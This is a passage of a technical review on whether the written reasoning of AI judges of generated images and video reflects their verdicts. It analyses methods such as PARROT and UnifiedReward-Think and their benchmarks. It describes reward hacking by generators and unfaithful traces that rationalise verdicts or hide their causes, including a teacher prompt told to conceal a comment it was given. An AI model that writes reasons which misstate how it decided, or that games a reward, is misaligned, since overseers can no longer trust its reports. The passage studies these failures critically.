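# Faithfulness of Reasoning in AI Judges of Generated Images, Video and Speech

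## What a reasoning judge does and what makes its reasoning faithful

A reward model for images takes a prompt and one or more images generated from it, and estimates how much people would like them. Developers use these estimates in place of human ratings when they train a generator or pick among its outputs. Many reward models return only a number. Others write out reasons before they give a score or name a winner, and similar judges exist for video and speech. Even when the verdict is correct, the written reasons may not describe how the judge reached it.

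### Why developers train image generators with reward models

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Training on captioned pictures teaches a generator what a picture with a given caption tends to look like, but not which of two such pictures a user would prefer. An image can match its caption well and still show a hand with six fingers or an extra object. People spot these faults easily, but reinforcement learning needs ratings for a constant stream of new images, far more than annotators can supply. Developers therefore collect human choices between images once, train a reward model to predict them, and use that model to rate the generator's later images.

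Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, argue that preference models determine how well a generator follows its user's intent and how well it handles material unlike its training data. If a preference model used as the reward model has a blind spot, the generator can learn to exploit it and get higher scores for worse pictures, which researchers call reward hacking.

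ImageReward, published in 2023 and trained on 137,000 expert comparisons, is typical of the early models in that it takes a prompt and an image and returns a single score. According to Gambashidze and colleagues, ImageReward and its contemporary PickScore do well on images like those in their training data but poorly on images from newer generators.

A generative reward model, or judge, writes a reasoning trace, perhaps a paragraph comparing two images, and then a verdict. A score of 0.71 alone would not show whether the problem was the number of objects, the colour or the lighting. The judge is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. A VLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, so the trace can influence the verdict. But the verdict can also draw directly on the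 prompt and the images. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), a study of text models, describes one route from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer and a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. Both routes can produce the same text.

### Pairwise and pointwise judging

A pairwise judge receives two outputs for the same prompt and names the better one. A pointwise judge receives a single output and gives it a score, say from 1 to 4. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the two. If outputs A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that people prefer A is

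$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. To train a scalar reward model on human choices, developers adjust the model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

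A judge that writes its verdict in words doesn't produce such a score directly, but one can extract something similar. Gambashidze and colleagues take the model's internal values for the two possible verdict tokens and pass their difference through the same S-shaped function. To rank many images for one prompt, they compare each with a single randomly chosen anchor image instead of comparing every pair. They also tried pointwise scoring and found that it generalised poorly. A judge trained on ratings of older images gave the highest scores to most newer ones, so it could no longer distinguish between them. Pointwise scoring remains in use alongside pairwise comparison because training a generator often requires a score for each image.

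### Two ways to train a judge

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge on example inputs paired with finished answers, which include both a trace and a verdict and are often written by a larger teacher model. Training raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the input and the preceding tokens, so the judge learns to imitate these answers. If the verdicts in the examples follow from their traces, the judge also learns to produce traces and verdicts that are consistent with each other. However, it can learn to do this without learning to derive the verdict from the trace.

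Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains the judge on its own answers. The judge writes several complete answers for one pair of images, and a rule gives each a reward, in the simplest case 1 if the verdict matches the human choice and 0 if it does not. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so each right answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The update then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the judge learns nothing from the pair. GRPO also limits how fast the judge changes, by giving no further credit for shifting an answer's probability beyond a set limit and by penalizing drift from a fixed reference model. When only the verdict is rewarded, a lucky guess after a nonsensical trace gets the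 same reward as a careful comparison. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) defend this arrangement for their judge UnifiedReward-Think in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, arguing that a correct verdict implicitly validates the trace.

### Four properties of a trace

Much of the later work starts from a distinction in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be either one without the other. Beyond this distinction, different groups have divided the concept of faithfulness differently, and *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, is based on the premise that no consensus definition exists. For judges of generated images, four properties need separate names.

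Reliance means that changing the content of the trace changes the verdict. Jia and colleagues call this necessity and point out that establishing it requires altering the trace and observing the effect on the answer, since reading transcripts is not enough. A trace that agrees perfectly with its verdict may still be a justification for a choice already made. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about models trained on synthetic problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a simple test for a single step. If replacing the step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step is irrelevant. They also require the trace to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion, which reliance alone does not guarantee. For example, a verdict might depend partly on the trace and partly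 on which image came first, even though the trace never mentions the order.

Sufficiency means that a reader of the trace who does not know the verdict can work it out. Jia and colleagues measure it by giving the reasoning to a second model and computing how uncertain that model remains about the answer. Of the four properties, sufficiency is the easiest to check and the easiest to satisfy superficially, since a trace that ends with a score for each image passes no matter what came before. Judges still fail it. Gambashidze and colleagues used a separate language model to check whether their GRPO-trained judge's verdicts contradicted its traces, and it flagged contradictions in 10.1 percent of cases. That figure depends on how accurately the separate model read the traces. A contradiction is the worst form of the failure, because the reader infers the wrong winner.

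A trace is grounded if its claims about the output are true. Grounding is not part of faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If a judge mistakes a shadow for a fourth cup and bases its decision on that, its trace can still be an accurate record of how it decided. Grounding matters because people who read a trace usually want to learn about the image as well as the judge.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, show that a rationale can be sufficient for a decision without being grounded in the image. They trained models to decide whether an image is persuasive for a given message, using rationales from teacher models. In samples of those rationales, the decision followed from the text in 98 to 100 percent of cases, but the image supported the text in only 80 to 86 percent. Automated judges produced both figures. The grounding judge agreed only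 moderately with human annotators, mostly because it rejected rationales that people accepted, so the true gap may be smaller. Lee and colleagues also edit the image to weaken the evidence a rationale cites, and check whether the model's confidence in its decision drops. This tests whether the cited feature affects the decision, but not whether the sentence about that feature does. They acknowledge that their measures cannot establish causal reliance on the rationale.

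Agreement with human reasons means that the trace names the considerations people based their judgment on. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this for judges of text by splitting each human explanation into separate points and counting how many also appear in the model's list. In one case, an expert preferred one set of advertisements to another for four reasons, including a missing product name and a broken length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the same winner but matched none of the four reasons, praising the emojis instead. The larger o3 also picked the winner and matched three. This count doesn't test whether a model relied on the reasons it lists, because it may list reasons people like to give while something else determines its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of this problem when they argue that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility.

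The main figure reported for a judge is usually preference accuracy, the share of output pairs on which it picks the one people preferred. This figure doesn't take the trace into account, so two judges with the same accuracy can differ on all four properties. Its realistic range is also narrow, because a coin toss scores 50 percent and people often disagree. On ImageReward's test set, Gambashidze and colleagues list a single human at 65.3 percent and their own best judge at 67.4. Each of the four properties is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. One way to express these is as a rate over many traces.

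Several papers on image generation use "text faithfulness" to mean prompt adherence, or how well the image shows what the prompt asked for. The judge in *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores each image on "text faithfulness" in this sense. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) likewise labels an image "faithful" if it correctly carries out a requested change, such as removing an object that blocks the view. Neither use concerns whether a judge's written reasons reflect its verdict.

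### Three red cups

In an invented example, the prompt is "three red cups on a table". Image A shows three red cups on a bare table, and image B shows four red cups with a window behind them. People choose A and explain that B has one cup too many. Four judges also choose A, so each has perfect preference accuracy on this pair, but their reasoning traces differ.

| Trace before the verdict "A" | Property that fails | How the failure comes to light |
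|---|---|---|
| "Image A has three red cups, as the prompt asks. Image B has four." | Reliance | Someone swaps the two counts in the text, and the judge still picks A. |
| "The images differ in the number of cups. The prompt asks for three, so the number should decide." | Sufficiency | A reader without the images cannot tell which one has three cups. |
| "Image A has three red cups. Image B has four cups, and one of them is blue." | Grounding | Every cup in image B is red. |
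| "The bare table in image A keeps attention on the cups. The window in image B distracts from them." | Agreement with human reasons | People named the number of cups, and nobody mentioned the window. |

Each trace can pass the other three tests. The trace that never mentions which image has three cups may still affect the verdict, since replacing "number" with "background" might change it to B. The remark about the window is true, clearly favors A, and may determine that judge's verdict. But on the next pair, where three cups stand in front of a window and four stand on a bare table, that judge wrongly picks the image with four.

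The trace that fails on reliance reads best of the four because it is correct and clear and gives the same reason as a human. But the judge may favour whichever image comes first, and a reader could not tell this from the text.

### What people do with the traces

People read traces to audit a judge. An engineer who sees the comparison of three cups with four will conclude that the judge counts objects, and will look elsewhere for the source of its errors. Barez and colleagues think this trust is common. They used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on written reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and estimate that 21.7 percent base a method or safety claim on the assumption that the text reflects the model's internal computation. Their evidence against that assumption comes from text models. In one experiment they cite, researchers inserted an answer into the prompt. Models usually went along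 with it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Barez and colleagues note a published caution that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness. Both models date from early 2025 and neither was judging images, so the percentages do not carry over to an image judge, though the reason for checking its traces still applies.

Some systems also feed the trace back to the generator. RationalRewards, by Wang and colleagues, turns its critique of an image into a revised prompt. Reliance hardly matters for this use, because a true remark that image B has one cup too many helps the generator whether or not the remark produced the verdict. Grounding matters a good deal, because the trace that calls the cup blue would lead the generator to repaint a cup that was already red.

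## Getting reasoning to train on from teachers and known answers

Most preference datasets for image generators list prompts, pairs of images and winners. For the three red cups, such a dataset would record that image A won but not that image B had an extra cup. These labels are enough to train a scalar reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Supervised fine-tuning of a judge that writes out its reasons also requires a reasoning trace for every pair. Annotators can write the traces by explaining their choices, but more often a larger model writes them, and it matters a good deal whether that model is first shown which image people picked.

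### Reasons written by people

In *LiFT*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 annotations of generated videos, each with a score and a written reason, though a model supplied part of the data. Annotators first removed faulty entries. The team then trained a reward model on half of the remaining entries, had it annotate the other half, and asked people to settle the disagreements. Finally, a model trained on the corrected set annotated the videos whose entries had been removed, and the team added them back to the dataset.

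Human-written reasons take a lot of work to collect. The clearest example is *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of VLMs' text answers to questions about images and video, rather than generated images. More than 50 annotators worked on it for two months, and eight experts checked their work. Questions in the category with long answers took over eight minutes each on average. The annotators' reasons were accurate but short, and training a judge to reproduce them brought no significant improvement. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o expand each reason, with instructions to add nothing speculative, and trained the judge on the expanded text. A five-word remark about an extra cup may be someone's whole reason for choosing image A, and anything GPT-4o adds to it is not that person's reason.

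Training can also compare a judge's reasoning with short human reasons instead of having the judge copy them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a study of text judges, rewards a judge when its critique resembles a human one. Removing that reward lowered the judge's results on every benchmark in the study, including benchmarks whose data came from a different source than the critiques.

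### Teachers that judge unaided

The simplest way to get reasoning traces is to show a strong VLM the prompt and both images and record what it writes. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) does this with a closed-source teacher. The teacher picks criteria suited to the prompt, explains its reasoning on each one, and names a winner for each criterion and overall. The student learns to reproduce all of this text. UnifiedReward-Think also starts from traces that GPT-4o wrote.

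An unaided teacher has the same information the student will have, so its reasons may have shaped its verdict. But its errors go into the training data. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate judge that Wang and colleagues tested for RationalRewards, and it disagreed with the human choice on 19.5 to 27.8 percent of pairs, depending on the benchmark.

Developers who have the human labels can discard traces that end in the wrong verdict. *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026), a paper on visual question answering, samples several responses per question and keeps the shortest one with a correct answer. This works less well for image preferences because a teacher that guesses between two images is right half the time, so half of those worthless traces would be kept. Filtering also removes many of the difficult pairs, since the teacher rarely gets them right.

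*Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* has an optional fallback for questions that remain unsolved after further attempts. The teacher receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a chain of reasoning that leads to it. The stored example omits the hint, so the student sees reasoning that appears to have found the answer without help.

### The reason as a hidden variable

RationalRewards uses this fallback as its main method. Its training procedure, Preference-Anchored Rationalization (PARROT), gives the teacher the human choice for every pair. Wang and colleagues compare this to how experts explain their evidence after forming an initial judgment. Because the teacher has the verdict before it writes its reasons, those reasons cannot have produced the verdict. The student is not given the label, so its own traces might still produce its verdicts.

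The justification for the procedure is a piece of probability theory. Let $x$ be the prompt and the two images, $y$ the human choice and $z$ a written reason for that choice. The dataset contains $x$ and $y$ but not $z$, which makes $z$ a hidden (or latent) variable. A student with parameters $\theta$ first writes a trace and then a verdict, so its probability of arriving at the human choice is a sum over every trace it might write:

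$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z P_\theta(z \mid x)\, P_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Nobody can compute a sum over all possible paragraphs. PARROT gets round this with a second distribution, $q(z \mid x, y)$, which describes the traces a teacher writes when it knows $y$. For any choice of $q$, the following inequality holds:

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,P_\theta(z \mid x)\big)$$

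The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, so raising it raises the minimum probability that the student can give to the human choice. The expectation measures how confidently the student reaches that choice when given a trace from the teacher. The other term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the teacher's distribution of traces is from the student's. It is zero if the student, without seeing the label, produces the same distribution of traces as the teacher does with the label, and it grows as the teacher's traces become less likely under the student.

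An example with invented numbers shows how the bound works. Suppose the student writes one of two traces about the cups. With probability 0.2 it counts them and then picks A with probability 0.9. Otherwise it comments on the lighting and picks A half the time. Its overall chance of picking A is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, whose natural logarithm is −0.54. The teacher, told that A won, always counts the cups. The expectation is then log 0.9, or −0.11, and the divergence is log(1/0.2), or 1.61, so the bound is about −1.7, well below the true value of −0.54. If the student is then trained to count the cups with probability 0.8, the divergence drops to 0.22, the bound rises to −0.33, and the student's chance of picking A rises to 0.82.

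This example assumes that the verdict depends on the trace, which the mathematics does not require. The factor $P_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is conditional on the images as well as the trace, so it can be high even when the student takes its verdict straight from the images. The joint probability splits into $P_\theta(z \mid x)$ and $P_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ by the chain rule, which holds for any judge, including one that always picks the first image. The split therefore does not encode the assumption that the rationale mediates the judgment, although Wang and colleagues write that it does. Mediation would require that the images make no further difference to the verdict once the trace is known, or $P_\theta(y \mid x, z) = P_\theta(y \mid z)$, and nothing in PARROT's objective enforces that.

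### Writing the traces and training the student

PARROT starts from about 80,000 human-labeled pairs, 30,000 for image editing and 50,000 for text-to-image generation. The teacher is Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open VLM. Its prompt contains the user's instruction, the images, a scoring rubric and a line that begins "Hint: human preference is". The rubric covers prompt adherence, physical and visual quality, text rendering and, for editing, how well the edit preserved the rest of the picture. For each aspect, the teacher writes a comparison, scores both images from 1 to 4 and names a winner. It ends with a summary.

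PARROT then filters the traces. It shows the teacher its own trace without the hint, asks it to name the preferred image, and keeps the trace only if the answer matches the human label. About 72 percent of the traces pass, which leaves roughly 57,600 pairs.

The student, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, learns from these traces by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It receives the prompt and images without the hint and is trained to produce the teacher's whole answer. Because the teacher's traces are fixed at this stage, raising their probability under the student is equivalent to reducing the divergence in the bound.

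Where people disagree, the student can't always match the teacher's traces, because it can't tell which vote the dataset recorded. If 60 percent of people prefer image A in a pair and the dataset records one person's vote, then over many such pairs the teacher justifies A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. The student minimizes its training loss by writing each kind of trace in the same proportion, though the filter may shift that proportion. The teacher's traces were confident because it had the answer, and the student learns to describe a decisive flaw in one image just as confidently, even when nothing in the two images settles which is better.

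### What the filter lets through

Wang and colleagues introduce the filter to make sure that a trace explains the preference, and they write that it discards hallucinated or uninformative traces. However, the version printed in their appendix is an easier test. The prompt contains the user's instruction, the whole trace, including its scores and summary, and a question about which image is preferred overall, with A, B and a tie as the permitted answers. The teacher's trace format also has a "Winner" line for each aspect, and the appendix mentions no step that removes these lines. The teacher can therefore answer by counting the "Winner" lines or, if they have been removed, by adding up the scores. A trace with four empty justifications would pass as long as the right image had the higher scores.

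Of the properties illustrated by the four traces about red cups, the filter tests only sufficiency. It could reject the trace that never mentions which image has three cups, but only if the trace came without scores. It would pass the false claim that one of the cups in image B is blue, because a wrong colour in B is a reason to prefer A. It would also pass the remark about the distracting window, which no human gave as a reason. In general, an invented defect passes whenever it counts against the image that people rejected.

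The appendix's example of a rejected hallucination fits this pattern. The teacher described a clear sunset in image A where there was none, and the trace failed because it led to the wrong winner. If people had preferred A, a trace praising the same sunset would have passed. A teacher that looked at the images again might notice the error, and Wang and colleagues' formula for the filter includes the images. But the filter's printed prompt doesn't mention any, whereas the prompts for writing traces list each image the teacher receives. If the filter doesn't receive the images, it can't distinguish real defects from invented ones.

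The number of surviving traces that contain false claims is unknown. It could be substantial, because the teachers' rationales in Lee and colleagues' study of persuasive images fitted the decision more often than they fitted the image. A stricter filter would remove the scores, winners and summary, then check each remaining claim against the image.

A failure rate of 28 percent is surprisingly high for such an easy test. Wang and colleagues found that some traces contained hallucinations, some were too vague to favour either image, and some favoured the losing image despite the hint, particularly when the two images were close in quality. They do not report how common each problem was. If the filter's result mostly depends on the winner stated in the trace, then most of the rejected traces stated the wrong winner or a tie, even though the teacher's prompt included the right answer.

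The hint may have changed few of the teacher's verdicts, and PARROT may work mainly by discarding the pairs on which the teacher disagreed with people. Without any hint, the same teacher agrees with people on 64 to 76 percent of benchmark pairs. These are not the training pairs, so the comparison with 72 percent is loose. Running the filter on traces written without the hint, for the same training pairs, would show how much the hint contributed.

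### From pairs to single images

A judge trained only on pairs often does poorly at assessing single images. PARROT therefore has the teacher assess each image of a surviving pair separately. The teacher receives the image, the rubric and the pairwise trace as a "relevant comment". It produces new justifications and scores, and the student trains on these and the pairwise traces.

The teacher's instructions forbid it to mention the comment and add, "Act as if you assess by your own judgement," because the student will have no such comment when it judges an image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an image's score may depend on which other image it was compared with, and they offer this instruction as a remedy. The instruction keeps the comparison out of the text, but the comparison can still affect the score. When it does, the teacher's trace conceals one of the causes of its verdict,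 which violates Barez and colleagues' requirement that a trace disclose every critical cause.

The order of the output matters even more for whether the scores depend on the reasoning. In the pairwise format, the justification for each aspect precedes the scores. In the single-image format, each score precedes its justification, and the prompt for critiquing new images at deployment keeps that order. A VLM generates text from left to right, so a justification that follows a score cannot have influenced it, though the remarks on prompt adherence could still affect the later score for visual quality. Wang and colleagues argue that their judge resists reward hacking because it has to reason before it emits scores. If the team used the templates as printed, the judge does so in the pairwise mode, but in the single-image mode that supplies scores to a generator, it gives each score before justifying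 it.

### RationalRewards' accuracy as a judge

Wang and colleagues measured preference accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, GenAI-Bench and the smaller EditReward-Bench. The first two have separate sets of pairs for text-to-image generation and editing. "Plain distillation" in the table is a student of the same size, trained on the same amount of teacher output, which the teacher wrote without the human labels.

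| Judge | RewardBench 2, text-to-image | RewardBench 2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training (8B) | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain distillation (8B) | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Teacher, used directly (32B) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
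| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 66.2 | 78.9 |

RationalRewards matches or slightly exceeds a teacher four times its size on every benchmark, which is possible because the human labels contain information that the teacher lacks. Some of the margins are too small to interpret. For example, EditReward-Bench has only 133 pairs, so the standard error of a score is about four points, twice the difference between student and teacher on that benchmark. RationalRewards trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6.3 points on text-to-image pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2 but leads it slightly on GenAI-Bench.

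The main evidence for PARROT is its comparison with plain distillation. RationalRewards leads the plainly distilled student by 6.8 points on text-to-image pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2 and by 17.3 on editing pairs from GenAI-Bench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the structured rationalization process, not just from access to a larger teacher. The comparison does show that access to the teacher isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the reasons account for the rest, because both students trained on written reasons. Only the reasons used to train RationalRewards incorporated human choices, about 57,600 of them, through the hint and the filter. A student with that many additional labels should predict human choices better, whatever the quality of its reasons.

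Plain distillation is also a weak baseline. On text-to-image pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2, the distilled model scores two points lower than it did before training, and on editing pairs from GenAI-Bench it scores 13.5 points below its teacher. Part of PARROT's lead may therefore reflect what was lost in the imitation itself.

Wang and colleagues do not report a control student trained on the same pairs and human labels without any reasons. The closest comparison in their results is with EditReward-7B, a scalar reward model for image editing. A version of RationalRewards built on a 7-billion-parameter model beats it by 1.3 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, 6.6 on EditReward-Bench and 10.0 on GenAI-Bench, using 30,000 editing pairs from EditReward's own dataset where EditReward used 200,000. This is decent evidence that PARROT gets more out of each label. But the two models differ in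 their training method and in the rest of their data, and only RationalRewards was trained with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Wang and colleagues attribute part of their data efficiency to knowledge already in the teacher.

Separating these influences would require training at least two more students, one on the human labels alone and the other on the labels plus the teacher's scores for each aspect, without the written justifications. If the second student did as well as RationalRewards, the benefit would come from the teacher's scores rather than its prose. If the prose did help, it might do so by teaching the student during training what to look for, and the student's verdicts then need not depend on the justifications it writes later.

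### Adding the assessments of specialist models

A teacher that knows the winner but misperceives the image will justify the right choice with wrong facts. One response, used in *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists* (Do, Yoon and colleagues, WACV 2026 workshop), is to add the output of specialist models to the teacher's prompt. One specialist lists the objects it detects, another estimates how much of the image consists of visual artifacts, and others describe the image's aesthetics or score its technical quality. For edited photographs, two more measure whether a face still looks like the same person and how much the whole picture has changed.

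The teacher model, InternVL3.5 with 14 billion parameters, receives the prompt, the images, these assessments and the human judgment, and writes a rationale for that judgment. Do and colleagues produced 55,000 such examples and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Like PARROT, their method treats the rationale as a hidden variable, but they don't describe a filter.

They report that this improves alignment with human judgment by up to 13 percent. The figure refers to a gain in correlation, not in preference accuracy. On AIGIQA-30K, a benchmark on which the judge rates single images, the Pearson correlation between its ratings and people's rose from 0.724 to 0.853. In their ablation, training on rationales written with the human judgment but without specialists raised the correlation to 0.767. Making specialists available during training but not at test time raised it to 0.798. Giving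 the judge the specialists' assessments again at test time added the remaining 0.055, the largest part of the gain.

That last portion has little to do with learning to reason. The specialist that scores technical quality reaches a correlation of 0.753 alone, so a judge given that score can do well by staying close to it. The first portion is ambiguous in the same way as PARROT's lead over plain distillation, because Do and colleagues drew some of their labels from AIGIQA-30K's own training set and trained no model on the labels alone. Rationales without specialists helped less on other benchmarks. Accuracy on ImageReward pairs rose from 59.2 to 59.5 percent, and the correlation for single ImageReward images fell from 0.419 to 0.386. With specialists in training and at test time, these measures reached 60.5 percent and 0.467.

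Specialists could plausibly make the rationales truer as well as the verdicts more accurate, since a judge would find it harder to write that there are three cups when a detector has found four. Do and colleagues did not measure this, but they describe an edited portrait on which GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, overlooked that the face was unchanged and chose the wrong edit. Given the face-similarity score, it cited the score and chose correctly. When they added the output of other specialists, it chose wrongly again.

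## Training the judge with rewards for correct verdicts

A judge that imitates a teacher needs a written trace for every pair, and it picks up the teacher's mistakes. Reinforcement learning needs only the human choice, because the judge writes its own traces and training favours those that end in the right verdict. In an early example, *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards* (Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM with GRPO and reached 64.9 percent on ImageReward. Over five points of that came from replacing the rating the judge wrote with the average rating implied by its token probabilities. The study had no comparison model trained without reasoning, so its results can't show what the reasoning contributed.

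UnifiedReward-Think is more informative, because Wang and colleagues report its accuracy after each stage of training and also test it without written reasons.

### Three stages of training

Wang and colleagues started with UnifiedReward, a 7-billion-parameter VLM introduced in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025). It was already trained to judge generated images and videos, as well as text answers to questions about them, and it gives its verdict directly or with a brief justification. The researchers wanted it to write longer traces that score each output on several dimensions and add up the scores.

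In the first stage, the cold start, GPT-4o wrote traces for 5,000 pairs of generated images. Wang and colleagues kept only the traces that ended in the correct verdict and fine-tuned the judge to reproduce them. None of these examples involved video, but the team expected the format to carry over because a video is a series of images.

In the second stage, the judge wrote its own traces for the rest of a collection of about 105,000 preference examples, nearly half of which concern text answers rather than generated images or videos. The team again kept the traces with correct verdicts and fine-tuned the judge on them, a procedure called rejection sampling.

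The examples that the judge got wrong went to the third stage, GRPO. Wang and colleagues reserved GRPO for these because it is expensive and has little to add where the judge already succeeds. For each example the judge wrote eight answers, and each answer received the reward

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The format reward is 1 if the trace and the verdict each appear inside the required tags, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy reward is 1 if the verdict exactly matches the human choice, and 0 otherwise. In all three stages, then, only the final verdict distinguishes one well-formed trace from another.

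### What the reward gives credit for

Suppose the pair with the red cups reaches the third stage. The judge writes eight well-formed answers, and six of them pick image A, as people did. The format reward adds 1 to every answer's score, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. The advantage (the amount by which GRPO strengthens or weakens an answer) is still about +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one.

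Suppose that four of the six right answers count the cups correctly, one falsely claims that a cup in image B is blue, and one only praises the bare table in A. All six get +0.58. GRPO applies this value to the whole answer, so the false claim becomes more likely along with the verdict. If one of the two wrong answers correctly counted four cups in B but still chose B, its accurate count gets −1.73 along with its verdict.

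Over many pairs, the reward can still favour good reasoning if the verdict depends on it. With these advantages, traces that count the cups average 0.9 × 0.58 − 0.1 × 1.73 = +0.35 if they lead to the right verdict 90 percent of the time. Traces about the lighting that are right half the time average −0.58, so the judge should gradually stop writing them. But if the judge takes its verdict straight from the images, the verdicts are equally accurate with either kind of trace, and training doesn't tend to remove the useless traces or the invented defects.

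A lucky guess gets more credit when fewer of the other answers in its group are right. When only one of eight answers is right, that answer's advantage is +2.65. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), a study of text models, reports a similar pattern for groups of five, where a lone correct answer gets +1.79 and each of four correct answers gets +0.45. The extra credit makes sense for a hard mathematics problem, where the one correct answer probably contains a useful step, but in a choice between two images the one correct answer may not contain one.

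The third stage probably has a higher proportion of such cases, since it consists of examples the judge got wrong. People will disagree on some of these pairs, so the judge can learn to write confident reasons for an arbitrary choice, as can a student trained on PARROT's traces.

### Gains from each stage

The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent after each stage, and the accuracy of a version of UnifiedReward that Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO to give verdicts without reasons. GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-Reward contain generated images and videos, and their figures exclude pairs that people rated as ties. VLRewardBench contains text answers about images. Its hallucination subset tests whether a judge notices when an answer describes something that isn't in the image.

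| Judge | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, video | VideoGen-Reward | VLRewardBench, overall | VLRewardBench, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 | 67.5 | 58.1 |
| After cold start | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 66.9 | 56.7 |
| After rejection sampling | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 72.1 | 64.9 |
| After GRPO | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO, no reasoning | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 | 69.0 | 59.1 |

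Training the judge to write like GPT-4o made it worse on every benchmark in the table. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge had learned the format of the reasoning but not yet how to use it to reach accurate verdicts.

They also write that GRPO brought the most substantial gains, which is true only when gains are measured from the original UnifiedReward. By that measure, GRPO added more than the first two stages combined on both video benchmarks and on the hallucination subset. Compared stage by stage, rejection sampling raised every figure in the table by more than GRPO did, including 3.4 points against 0.5 on generated images, but part of that increase only recovered losses from the cold start.

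For generated images, all three stages together gained only 1.6 points, though GenAI-Bench may understate the improvement. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* later reported that UnifiedReward-Think led UnifiedReward by 0.8 points on GenAI-Bench images but by 6.0 on Multimodal RewardBench 2. UnifiedReward-Think also has a version built on a newer VLM, and if the comparison used it, the newer VLM could account for some of that lead.

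The largest gain was 14.6 points, on the hallucination subset of VLRewardBench. Scores on the other two subsets, general questions and reasoning, rose by only 1.6 and 0.9 points. Catching a hallucination requires comparing a sentence with a picture, so this is a good sign that training improved the judge's use of the image. But those sentences come from the answers it judges, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the judge's own sentences about generated images became more accurate.

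The training data also contained no ties, so the judge always picks a winner. Its trace therefore has to describe a difference in quality even when people saw none.

Wang and colleagues attribute the success of their GRPO stage to modelling the reasoning explicitly, because the version without reasoning gained much less (1.0 point on the hallucination subset, compared with 14.6 for the full procedure). This comparison has two weaknesses. The version without reasoning skipped the first two stages, so it missed the fine-tuning on GPT-4o's traces and on the large set of correctly judged examples. GRPO is also poorly suited to a model that outputs only a verdict, because its samples vary less than samples that include written reasons. If such a judge picks image A with probability 0.95, all eight samples will be the same about two-thirds of the time. Their rewards are then equal, so the judge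 learns nothing from them, even if it is confidently wrong.

Supervised fine-tuning on the human choices alone would avoid this problem, because it can correct a confident mistake directly. A judge trained that way on the same examples would be a fairer control. Without that control, the 1.2-point advantage on generated images is weak evidence that reasoning helped. The advantages of 3.9 points on GenAI-Bench video and 13.6 points on hallucinations are harder to attribute to the extra training alone, though it could still account for some of each.

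### Accuracy without written reasons

The finished judge can also skip the trace and give its verdict at once. Wang and colleagues tested it both ways, with these results in percent:

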